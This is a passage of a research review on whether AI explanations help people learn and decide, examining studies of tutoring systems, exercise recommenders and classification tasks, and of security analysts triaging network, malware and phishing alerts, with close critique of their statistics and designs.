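The bias can also make hints look worse than they are, if struggling students seek the most help. In the experiment by Marwan, Williams and Price, people who asked for more hints with text on the first task did slightly worse on the second (r = −0.24), but this doesn't show that the hints harmed them.

Two of the studies above make comparisons of this kind. Lumapas and colleagues report that students with many high-graded comments opened explanations for 3.7 comments on average, and other students for 1.6. But the first group wrote about twice as many comments, so both groups opened explanations for about a quarter of their comments (27% and 24%). Bahel and colleagues found that students who looked at explanations for longer also learned more (a correlation of 0.5), but they calculated this across the automatic and optional groups together.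 The automatic group looked at explanations for longer and learned more, which could produce the correlation even if reading made no difference within either group. The two students in the optional group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

Showing explanations automatically brings the two effects closer together, and Pyrenees's one-sentence messages are short enough that most students probably read them. Students soon spend little time on longer explanations. When Bahel and colleagues had explanations open automatically, students looked at the first page for about 5 to 40 seconds on the first few occasions and for 5 seconds or less by the fourth. These students also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing than did students who had chosen to open them, but the differences were not statistically significant.

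If explanations stay optional, the experiment needs many more students. When only 40% of students open them, a standardised effect of 0.5 on those who do becomes 0.2 across the whole group, and the number of students needed per group rises from 63 to 393.

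## Explained recommendations and what learners retain without the AI

A student who gets more answers right with an AI's help may have learned something or may just be copying, and researchers have to take the AI away to find out. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for people without one. In rounds without the assistant, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had scored highest with help tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31). *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant that would supply the answer on request. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the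 people who had used it did worse and persisted less than the others.

Neither experiment varied explanations. To test whether explanations help people learn, researchers need a test before the AI support, a period of practice with it and a test afterwards without it. Suppose such an experiment produces these invented results:

| Group | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 55% | 60% |
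| Advice only | 50% | 75% | 56% |
| Advice with explanation | 50% | 76% | 62% |

Explaining the AI's advice improves performance by only 1 point while the AI is present but by 6 points afterwards. Four of those 6 points make up for harm done by the advice, because people who practised with explained advice end up only 2 points ahead of people who practised alone.

Without the first row, the 12-point gain in the explanation group would look like the AI's work, although practice alone produced a gain of 10. Something similar happened with real logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People with cheap access to AI help improved by 1.32 correct answers per minute between the first and last stages, which looks good until one sees that people with no AI improved by 1.95. (The evidence for that difference is weak, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.)

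The final test also needs new questions of the same difficulty. If only some groups find out during practice whether their answers were right, that feedback may account for any difference in learning.

### Explained exercises in a Japanese high school

Dai, Takami and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond recommendation acceptance*, tested explanations in a real mathematics course. Their system recommends exercises as follows:

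1. It picks out the mathematical concepts in each exercise. "Find the set of all positive divisors of 12", for example, involves "set" and "positive divisor".
2. It estimates how well a student has mastered each concept from her past answers to exercises that involve it.
3. It uses those estimates to predict her chance of solving each exercise.
4. It calculates how much her estimated mastery would rise if she solved it.
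5. Among exercises of suitable difficulty, it recommends the five with the largest expected rise.

The estimates can look odd to a student. *What's more important when developing math recommender systems* (Dai, Flanagan and Ogata, 2026) includes an example in which the system gives a student a 67% chance of solving an exercise she has already solved, because she failed another one on the same concept. This later paper compares ways of choosing exercises and reports what 12 people thought of the explanations, but it doesn't test learning.

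In the classroom experiment, the team randomly assigned four classes to see only the recommended exercises and three to see explanations as well. The explanations included a panel showing the student's estimated mastery of each concept, and the difficulty and expected rise in mastery next to each exercise. Everyone had to complete 20 set exercises and 10 recommended ones over a short holiday, then took a regular school test without the system. Of the 276 students, the main analysis included the 158 who had opened the recommendations and taken both the school test and an earlier midterm.

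| Average per student | Recommendations only (81) | With explanations (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed recommendations clicked | 12.6% | 17.5% |
| Recommended exercises clicked | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Recommended exercises answered | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| All exercises answered | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Change in test standing (standard deviations) | −0.13 | +0.13 |

The explanations had no clear effect on whether students accepted recommendations. Students who saw explanations clicked on a larger share of the recommendations on their screens (one-sided p = 0.075), but looked at fewer recommendations and clicked on fewer in total.

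Students who received explanations scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on the test. This would be a useful gain from such a small change to the software, but the evidence is thin. The reported p-value of 0.048 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.10. Both values treat students as independent, although the team assigned whole classes. If classmates' results were even slightly alike (an intraclass correlation of 0.05, with about 23 analysed students per class), the two-sided p-value would be about 0.3.

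There are other reasons for caution:

- The school had no time for a test on the topic beforehand, so Dai and colleagues used the midterm, which students had taken two months before the experiment and which covered other topics. The last row of the table therefore measures how students moved relative to their peers, rather than how much they learned about this topic.
- The analysis included 65% of the students in the explanation classes and 51% of those in the other classes. Nobody could see an explanation before opening the recommendations, so the classes may have differed in some other way, such as how firmly teachers encouraged students to use the system.
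- The seven test problems came from the same books as the exercises, so some students may have already practised them.

If the gain is real, it didn't come from doing more exercises. Dai and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped students see what they did and didn't know. As evidence, they report that among the 36 weaker students who received explanations, those who viewed more recommendations improved more (r = 0.37). But this was one of ten correlations they tested across weaker and stronger students, and keener students may have both viewed more recommendations and improved more. If their suggestion is right, the mastery panel might help just as much without recommendations. An experiment could test this by showing every student the panel but only half of them the reasons for each recommendation.

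### Predicting sequences and recognising cities

The most favourable evidence that explanations help people learn comes from a laboratory task. In *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), 458 people tried to predict the next symbol in a fixed sequence that contained some random errors. For the first 40 of 80 predictions, one group had AI advice, another had AI advice with explanations, and a third had no AI. All three groups made the last 40 predictions without support. People who had explanations learned faster than both other groups and recovered better after losing the AI. Explanations helped much less on harder sequences.

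This experiment included all the necessary groups and tested how people performed without the AI. But participants predicted the same sequence throughout, so the test showed whether they had learned that pattern, not whether they could find a new one.

Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, used a task with more variety. They showed 573 people ten Google Street View photographs each and asked whether each photograph came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each answer, people saw the AI's answer as feedback, but they never learned the true city. The AI had been right about 88% of the time in earlier testing. About half of the people also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the AI, such as the red brick buildings typical of Hamburg.

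People gave their own answer for each photograph before seeing the AI's, so higher scores with explanations would suggest they had learned from earlier photographs. The published correlation implies that explanations raised scores by about 0.25 out of 10, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). The experiment had no test beforehand and no final stage without the AI, so it can't show whether that small gain would last.

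Förster and colleagues report that explanations led people with less prior knowledge to rate their own learning more highly. The paper calls this rating the "learning outcome", but it had almost no relationship with the number of photographs people got right (a correlation of 0.06). The explanations changed how informative people found the feedback, which was closely associated with how much they thought they had learned.

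The role of prior knowledge is also uncertain. The team counted anyone who had visited Germany or Israel as having more prior knowledge, and 249 of the 573 participants were from Germany. Explanations made the feedback seem more informative to people who had visited neither country (by 0.29 standard deviations, p < 0.05) but not to the others (0.03). The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13 by a rough calculation from the group sizes). The estimated direct effect of explanations on actual scores was instead larger for people who had visited (0.18, against 0.06), though neither figure was significant at the 5% level.

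### Identifying bees and comparing meals

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found no learning. They asked 1,200 crowd workers, in six groups of 200, to tell apart three species of wild bee in 30 photographs, ten before AI support, ten with it and ten afterwards. One group saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw its confidence. The other four saw the answer, the confidence and an explanation, which either marked the visual features that had mattered (two groups) or showed three similar photographs that the AI had classified the same way (two groups).

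Accuracy rose in every group while the AI was present, by about as much without explanations as with them. On the last ten photographs, accuracy fell back to about its starting level.

The explanations did affect how people responded to the AI's errors. People who saw only its answer and confidence agreed with 52% of its wrong answers. Agreement rose to 63% or 69% among those who also saw similar photographs, depending on how the photographs were chosen, and fell to 45% or 48% among those who saw marked features. A misidentified bee came with three photographs that looked like it, which probably made the wrong answer more convincing. In the earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, however, examples of similar meals had helped people catch errors.

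The result may understate what explanations can teach. Participants could look back at a labelled example of each species at any time, so they had little need to remember anything, and they may have been tired by the last ten photographs. No group practised without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the AI hindered the improvement that normally comes with practice.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) gives a better idea of what might prevent learning. People saw two meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, one before the AI's help, one with it and one after. Every version of the help included a short explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".

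Across three experiments, the researchers changed how the simulated AI presented that sentence. They also included two kinds of question without AI. After answering one kind, people learned only whether they were right, and after the other they also saw the explanatory sentence. The scores below are the share of the possible improvement that people achieved on the final question.

| What the AI showed | Learning with the AI | Right-or-wrong feedback only | Feedback and explanation |
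|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs helped people answer correctly while the AI was present, but only the third taught them more than right-or-wrong feedback did. The team repeated the third experiment with new participants, all unpaid volunteers, and got the same result. Most of the original participants were paid crowd workers, so the result doesn't seem to depend on who took part.

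Gajos and Mamykina argue that a recommendation lets people answer without thinking about the explanation. When people see only an explanation, such as "avocados are a significant source of fat", they have to work out which meal is the right answer. Even with explanations alone, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than those who don't (0.39 against 0.26, p = 0.02).

None of the three experiments had a group that saw a recommendation without an explanation, so they don't measure what explanations add to advice. The AI was also always right. With an AI that makes mistakes, people who see only explanations might learn false facts.

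### From laboratory tasks to courses

Of these experiments, only Dai and colleagues' took place in a real course. The others used online or laboratory tasks that participants had little reason to get better at. Gajos and Mamykina deliberately studied incidental learning, which is a by-product of doing something else. Students facing an exam have more reason to study explanations, but students using tutoring systems often left them unopened.

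A bigger difference is that the laboratory AIs gave people the answer, whereas an exercise recommender only chooses the question. The student still has to solve it, so she gets all the practice even if she accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons. The finding that recommendations stop people from thinking about explanations is therefore more relevant to tutors that give hints or answers than to systems that choose exercises. In those systems, explanations serve other purposes, such as persuading a student to try a useful exercise or showing her which topics to revise.

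### Why the results disagree

One possible reason is that some explanations contain a reusable rule. Someone who knows how a fixed sequence continues can use that on every later trial. A patch of colour over a photograph of Hamburg is harder to reuse, because the learner has to work out that red brick is the clue. The pension explanations that beat empty ones in the experiment by Shymanski and colleagues also stated reusable rules.

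People can also learn false rules from explanations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style with no AI, correct advice alone, or correct advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task when they later did it alone, even though the advice had been correct. This is good evidence that people sometimes learn the reasons as well as the answers. *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching*, by contrast, found pairs of tasks in which explanations during the first improved people's understanding of the second.

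But a reusable rule isn't enough for people to learn. Gajos and Mamykina used the same kind of sentence throughout, and whether people learned from it depended on how they received it. The bee species differ in just two features, the colour and texture of the thorax and of the abdomen, yet people learned nothing measurable from explanations that marked relevant features.

There is only poor evidence that people learn more if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Answering first didn't help in the second experiment by Gajos and Mamykina. The people judging Street View photographs also answered first, with little measurable benefit. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, contrastive explanations shown after people had answered did not teach significantly more than ordinary explanations (*d* = 0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.40).

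The information people get after their first answer may matter more. Among people who answered first in the second meal experiment, those who then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation scored 0.12 for learning, while those who then got right-or-wrong feedback with an explanation scored 0.35. The feedback was certain, whereas the researchers had told participants that the AI was sometimes wrong. People may remember a fact better when they know it is true, or pay more attention to it when they know they have just made a mistake. The Street View participants never found out the true city, which may be why they learned so little. A tutoring system usually has the correct answer, so it can avoid this problem.

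The timing of the test explains less. The laboratory experiments tested people in the same session, and the median participant in the first meal experiment finished all 24 questions in six minutes. Learning should be easiest to show on an immediate test, yet the bee experiment found none and the sequence experiment found some. The school test in Japan came after the holiday, and its result was positive but weak.

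None of these experiments shows what people remember weeks later. Measuring that would require a second test after a longer gap, during which neither group used the system. It would also need more participants at the start, because some would not return.

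## Analysts judging network and malware alerts

Large organisations defend their networks with a security operations centre, a team of analysts that often works around the clock. Firewalls, servers, laptops and malware scanners send records of their activity to a central platform, where rules and machine-learning classifiers raise an alert when something looks like an attack. An analyst opens the alert, looks up the machines and users involved, and either dismisses it or passes it on for investigation. Most alerts come from harmless activity, though often that activity does resemble an attack, as when a company runs its own scheduled scan for weak points.

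### Why a list of features is hard to interpret

A traditional detection rule comes with a reason that an analyst can check. Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten operations-centre staff an alert about a scan by nmap, a program that probes networks for open connections. The rule behind it raises an alert when one address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The staff also saw a similar alert from a neural network, with SHAP scores for its three most influential features:

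| Feature | Value | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | "No next header for IPv6" | 0.18 |
| Time to live (limits how many routers a packet can pass through) | 254 | 0.14 |
| TCP window (how much data the sending machine can accept) | 0 | 0.09 |

A doctor who sees a coloured patch on a medical image can look at the tissue underneath, but an analyst who sees "time to live: 254" has to know which values are normal on that network, then open another program to find the packets. The deciding fact may not be in the traffic. For example, whether a network scan is an attack can depend on who owns the scanning machine, and a feature attribution can't include information the model never received.

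The staff Eriksson and Grov interviewed saw some value in the scores. One said the scores showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work. But as a group, they thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyse, and that the neural network's alerts took more skill to interpret. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, the 18 security practitioners found highlighted features useful for checking a model. But they wanted context, such as links to earlier events, to understand an attack and decide how to respond.

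Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (*Too Much to Trust?*, 2025) surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 about explanations of AI output in security operations centres. Participants were willing to accept the output of a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That willingness would be harmful if wrong alerts came with equally convincing evidence, but a survey of preferences can't show whether they do.

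### Explanations added to a live malware classifier

The best evidence on whether working analysts use explanations comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added feature attributions to a classifier that already checked PDFs and macros (small programs embedded in documents) for malware. Eleven analysts took turns handling its alerts. Their main dashboard showed the classifier's verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. In a separate file-scanning program, they could open a chart of the ten features that had most influenced the verdict, with red bars for features that suggested malware and green bars for those that counted against it.

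The team used software logs to record what analysts did, so the study didn't interrupt their work. The logs covered 2,834 alerts. Analysts promoted 17 of these to "events" for deeper investigation, and the study examines those 17.

| | Before the new charts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days of logs | 36 | 43 |
| Events | 9 | 8 |
| Events in which an analyst opened an explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst agreed with the classifier's verdict | 9 of 9 | 6 of 7 |

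(The last row leaves out an event for which the classifier's verdict was "uncertain".)

In the first period, analysts could already open an older, less organised version of the explanations in the scanning program. The study therefore compares two ways of presenting explanations and does not show how analysts work without any.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues conclude that analysts made little use of the new charts and that the charts did not make their decisions more accurate. The logs support the claim about use better than the claim about accuracy, because they record whether an analyst agreed with the classifier but not whether either was right. An analyst disagreed with the classifier only once, when its verdict was "benign", and that investigation was still open when the study ended.

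Nyre-Yu and colleagues found several reasons for the low use:

- The charts were in a collapsible menu in a different program from the one where analysts made their decisions. The team held a day of training, but some analysts missed it and gave that as their reason for not using the charts.
- Analysts had evidence that was easier to use, including the suspicious file itself. The classifier was one of several detectors, which often disagreed, so studying the reasoning of one of them was not a quick way to reach a decision.
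- Checking the classifier was not part of the job. Analysts seemed to trust its verdicts already and used other tools to confirm them.
- Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" meant little to anyone who hadn't built the model. The chart also didn't show which part of the file had produced a feature, or how confident the classifier was.

The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the explanations. They look for its mistakes and choose new training examples, so they need to know why it made a prediction. Their interest makes sense because feature attributions describe the model, though the team interviewed only three of them.

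### What a before-and-after study of this size can show

Analysts opened explanations in 22% of events before the change and 25% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of about 34 percentage points to an increase of about 40, so the new charts could have doubled or halved the use of explanations without a detectable difference in these logs. The comparison of times is even weaker. Events in which someone opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it, but each average comes from only two events, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day.

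Measuring accuracy would take far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% correct, the team would need about 200 events before the change and about 200 after it. At the rate of 17 events in 79 days, each period would last two and a half years. If analysts opened the explanation in only a quarter of events, the average benefit would be smaller, as with optional explanations in tutoring systems, and the team would need nearly twenty times as many events.

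Attackers' methods and the classifier would probably also change over several years. Randomly choosing which alerts get the chart would keep these changes from biasing the comparison, though seeing the chart on one alert could still affect how an analyst judges the next.

A small deployment is better suited to finding out why people ignore a tool. A laboratory experiment that puts the explanation beside every alert would not have shown that analysts don't open another program to find it. The team also invited all 11 analysts to rate the charts, but only one replied, so the logs provided more evidence than the questionnaire.

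### Helping novices choose what to look at

The ContextBuddy tool learns from analysts which surrounding information to look at when judging an alert, and suggests that information to the user. Thirteen people tested it, nearly all new to intrusion detection.

| Condition | Alerts judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 65.4% |
| One-time suggestions | 86.5% |
| Iterative suggestions | 65.4% |

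One-time suggestions raised accuracy by 21.1 points (p = 0.008), and participants also judged alerts 24% faster. The percentages match 34, 45 and 34 correct answers out of 52, or four alerts per person in each condition, so the gain amounts to 11 more correct answers among 13 people. It would remain significant after correcting for testing two versions of the tool. It is harder to explain why the iterative version did not raise accuracy. If the suggested information helped, both versions should have produced some gain. Perhaps the repeated suggestions distracted participants, or the four alerts in one condition were easier.

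The experiment varied how people chose context for an alert. It can't show what an explanation adds to advice, because that would require giving everyone the same verdict and explaining it to only some of them. It does fit what Mink and colleagues heard from practitioners, who wanted surrounding facts more than an explanation of the model. Learning where to look may help novices more than experienced analysts, who already have a routine.

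### Four explanation styles in one dashboard

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four styles of explanation on a simulated security dashboard. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, and some of the alerts came from anonymised internal data. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Everyone used all four styles, in an order that varied from person to person.

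| | Confidence display | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

One counterfactual, for example, was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sending address had not been on a list of known threats. Some counterfactuals came with sliders for trying other values. In the last column, people saw a confidence bar and could open a written rationale beneath it.

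People in the first column's condition saw a confidence score, which counts as part of the advice, but they could also hover over the display to see how the AI's confidence would change if the data were different. This is a limited counterfactual explanation. No group therefore received advice alone, and the 17-point gap between the first and last columns can't be read as the effect of adding an explanation. The experiment also had no unaided condition, so it can't show whether the AI's advice helped at all, and Rajhans does not report how often that advice was right.

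Each accuracy figure comes from 96 answers, four per person, so the 17-point gap is a difference of about two thirds of a correct answer per person. The paper describes rotating the order of the styles, but not rotating the alerts among them. If the same four alerts always appeared with the same style, one easy alert could account for much of the gap.

The reported statistics also look too strong. Rajhans gives an F of 18.42 for accuracy. F compares the differences between the styles with the random variation in people's scores. With four alerts, a person can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so that variation should be large. If each answer were independently right or wrong at the reported rates, F would be about 3, which is barely significant (p ≈ 0.04). An F of 18 would require people's scores to follow almost the same pattern across the four styles. The ranking may still be right, but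 the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-values suggest.

Rajhans calls the trust row "trust calibration", but its figures come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher figure means more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted. Rajhans also reports that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically, and recommends treating all the results with caution because the sample was small.

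### The missing advice-only group

No published randomised experiment appears to have given security analysts the same AI verdicts on network or malware alerts with and without explanations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) involved 167 analysts, but it concerned emails and showed the AI's verdicts and reasons together. Roden's Cry Wolf experiment varied the share of false alarms and included no explanations.

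The gap reflects how rarely security research tests explanations on users. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on explainable machine learning in security and found user studies in only 14% of it, with a median of eight participants. *PROVEX* (2025) is typical of the rest. It presents an intrusion detector that highlights the most unusual links in a chain of events, such as a web server starting an unexpected program. The detector's developers judged these explanations using their own analysis and feedback from peers. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) still describes studies of how trust signals affect analysts' decisions as scarce.

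In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) describe a more recent simulation, but it can't show whether explanations help because every participant received recommendations with brief explanations. They report that people who saw a misleading recommendation early on kept overriding the AI later. But they also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear who the comparison group was.

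The nearest thing to the missing experiment is the test of ExTriage, an alert-sorting system described by Poinkar and Kazi (2026), in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*. They asked 24 professional analysts to judge 30 alerts in each of three conditions:

| What analysts saw | Average time per alert |
|---|---|
| The AI's label only | 47.3 seconds |
| Label and SHAP scores | 15.4 seconds |
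| Label, SHAP scores and a counterfactual | 8.2 seconds |

Analysts were more accurate in both explanation conditions than with the label alone (p < 0.001), and adding the counterfactual to the SHAP scores raised accuracy by 7.3 points (p = 0.003). This appears to be the strongest result in favour of explanations in security, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

Poinkar and Kazi don't give the accuracy for any of the three conditions, so readers can't calculate how much the SHAP scores added. They also don't report the order of the conditions or whether it varied, so practice may explain some of the gain. The label-only time is almost identical to the 47 seconds they list for analysts working without AI, so either a highly accurate classifier's verdict saved almost no time, or the label-only condition and the unaided baseline are the same measurement.

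The reported effects are also oddly large. Analysts supposedly read a chart and a counterfactual, and reached a decision, in about a sixth of the time they needed with only a label. Accepting every AI verdict wouldn't explain the difference, because that should have been just as quick with the label alone. Some of the paper's references are also wrong. For example, it cites an article on companies' adoption of generative AI for a finding about analysts' fatigue.

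The design could work if someone repeated it with a random order and full reporting. Suppose analysts' scores vary about as much as those of the radiologists in the language-model trial, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and correlate at 0.5 between conditions. Twenty-four analysts would then give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. A sample of that size is too small to detect an average-sized effect, but large enough to confirm or rule out the kind of benefit Poinkar and Kazi report.

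### Is the right verdict enough?

All these experiments score analysts' verdicts, but a field study without any AI suggests that this leaves out much of the job. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from their own network, with their usual tools and 30 minutes in total. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was real and write down why.

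| Case | Real threat? | Right verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted connections by software developers | No | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows testing its internet connection | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from a Wi-Fi device | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, already quarantined | Yes | 10 | 4 |

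The verdict was right in 60 of 72 cases (83%), but only 22 of the 57 explanations analysts wrote (39%) were valid. Some of the invalid explanations just repeated the name of the alert, such as "Suspected Botnet". (The last column adds up to 23, but the paper gives the total as 22.)

Luck accounts for part of the gap. Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who dismissed every alarm would have scored 67%. If analysts guessed at random whenever they didn't know, a score of 83% would mean they knew the answer in two thirds of cases and guessed right in another sixth. By that estimate, lucky guesses made up about a fifth of the correct verdicts, but nearly two thirds of correct verdicts had no valid explanation. The analysts must often have recognised that something looked normal without working out why, or known why and explained it badly in writing. Moosmann and colleagues accept that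 both are possible, and most of the analysts said they had too little time.

An analyst's reason for a verdict matters because other people act on it. A colleague who takes over the case needs to know what the analyst found, and a customer may ask why the team dismissed an alarm. An analyst who dismisses the Wi-Fi alarm for the wrong reason may also dismiss a real attack that produces similar traffic. An AI explanation might improve analysts' reasons without changing their verdicts, and an experiment that scored only verdicts would show no effect.

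If the reasons are scored as well, people in the explanation group can copy them from their screens. The beginner programmers who explained their hints with the text still in view may have done the same. One remedy is to ask what should happen next, such as isolating a machine or correcting a faulty rule, since the answer depends on the cause of the alert. Another is to test everyone afterwards on new alerts without AI. In either case, markers shouldn't know which group wrote the answers.

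Marking the answers also takes work. In the field study, three researchers coded them and initially agreed on 82% of the codes. The correct verdict can also be disputed. The paper's table lists the Windows connection test as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote lists it as a true alarm and notes that the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who dismissed the alert were wrong.

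## Analysts and users judging suspicious emails

An email is easier to check than most network alerts, because the person judging it can read the message, look at the sender's address and see where the links lead. If an explanation points to one of these, they can check it themselves.

### Microsoft's trial of its own agent

Many companies ask staff to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening something harmful. Most reported emails are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent gives each reported email a verdict and a short written rationale, and puts those it considers malicious first. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails.

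| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What they saw from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent called malicious came first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Same as the Blind group | Verdict, rationale and how often its verdicts are right |

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so the team had to create errors to see how analysts would respond to them. To make a false clearance, the team changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 message got the rationale for a genuine one. The team also created false alarms, and checked that no detail in a false rationale obviously contradicted the email.

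Among each analyst's 25 emails, the agent cleared one malicious email and flagged one harmless email as malicious. It was right about the other four malicious emails and 19 harmless ones, so 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its clearances were correct.

Bono's headline result is an estimate that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. In the trial, every analyst judged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what the Aware group's rate would have been if they had skipped the emails the agent cleared, as the product intends. The estimate also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent has 80% precision and 80% sensitivity, the estimate falls to 3.1 times.

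Much of the gain comes from skipping emails the agent has cleared. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, someone who reads everything opens about 8.5 emails for each malicious one, while someone who reads only what a perfect agent flags opens one. Bono ran the same calculation for the Blind group and attributed 83% of the gain to skipping cleared emails and 17% to the verdicts and rationales together. Skipping cleared emails would make analysts about 5.5 times as productive, and seeing the verdicts and rationales would raise that to 6.5. The paper gives no confidence interval for this split.

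Bono also reports that F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Part of this rise was guaranteed, because analysts who see only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. With the less accurate agent, F1 was 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 that such an agent would score alone. The analysts' review raised precision from 80% to 88% but lowered sensitivity from 80% to 70%, because they dismissed about one in eight of the malicious emails the agent had flagged.

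### When the agent wrongly cleared an email

The results for the full queue show how analysts responded to right and wrong verdicts.

| | Control | Aware | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email, agent right: analyst caught it | 82% | 88% | 0.367 |
| Harmless email, agent right: analyst cleared it | 65% | 86% | 0.009 |
| Harmless email, agent wrong: analyst called it malicious | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
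| Malicious email, agent wrong: analyst missed it | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |

The last row is clear evidence of overreliance. Even with only one false clearance per analyst, the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference runs from about 12 to 46 points.

Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking, since the Aware group accepted false alarms about as often as the control group raised them unaided. The Aware group also spent 53% longer on malicious emails. But the interval for the 6-point difference on false alarms runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial could have missed substantial overreliance there too.

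The rationales may help explain the difference between the two kinds of error, if that difference is real. When the agent judged a fake DocuSign notification malicious, it cited a suspicious link, which an analyst can look for. When it cleared another email, it mostly reported finding nothing wrong, which an analyst can check only by repeating the investigation.

Agreeing with the AI's clearances still raised scores overall under the trial's scoring, which gave four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Over a full queue, the Aware group gained about 4.0 points by clearing more harmless emails (19 × 0.21) and lost about 1.2 points on the malicious email that the AI wrongly cleared (4 × 0.29). The overall effect would be a loss if missing an attack did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to imagine for a stolen password.

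Bono argues that analysts should not review cleared emails at all, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. Yet the Aware group caught 54% of the false clearances, and nobody would catch them if analysts skipped those emails. The price was roughly 36 minutes of reading per queue. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

### The group that was missing

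The trial had no group that saw the verdict without the rationale, which is the first thing to look for on the earlier checklist. Its three groups allow these comparisons:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Blind and control | Order of the emails |
| Aware and Blind | Verdict, rationale and stated accuracy |
| Aware and control | All of the above |

To measure the effect of the rationales, Microsoft would have needed to compare the Aware group with a fourth group that had the same sorted queue, verdicts and stated accuracy but no rationales.

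Even the rise in missed emails from 17% to 46% may not be entirely due to the verdict and rationale. In the Aware group, the false clearance was always among the last 20 emails, after the ones the agent had flagged, and analysts may have noticed that nearly all the emails at that stage were harmless. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report it.

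A repeat of the trial would also need to make sure analysts read the rationale. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the rationale was in a text file in the evidence folder, and analysts' pay depended partly on speed. Bono doesn't report how many opened the file. If few did, a fourth group would probably have performed much like the Aware group, however good the rationales were.

It would also need more analysts. If each analyst saw one false clearance, detecting a fall in the miss rate from 46% to 36% would take about 375 analysts per group. Showing each analyst several false clearances would reduce that number, but unless the queue were also longer, the agent would be less accurate than the analysts had been told.

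### Spam predictions with and without feature scores

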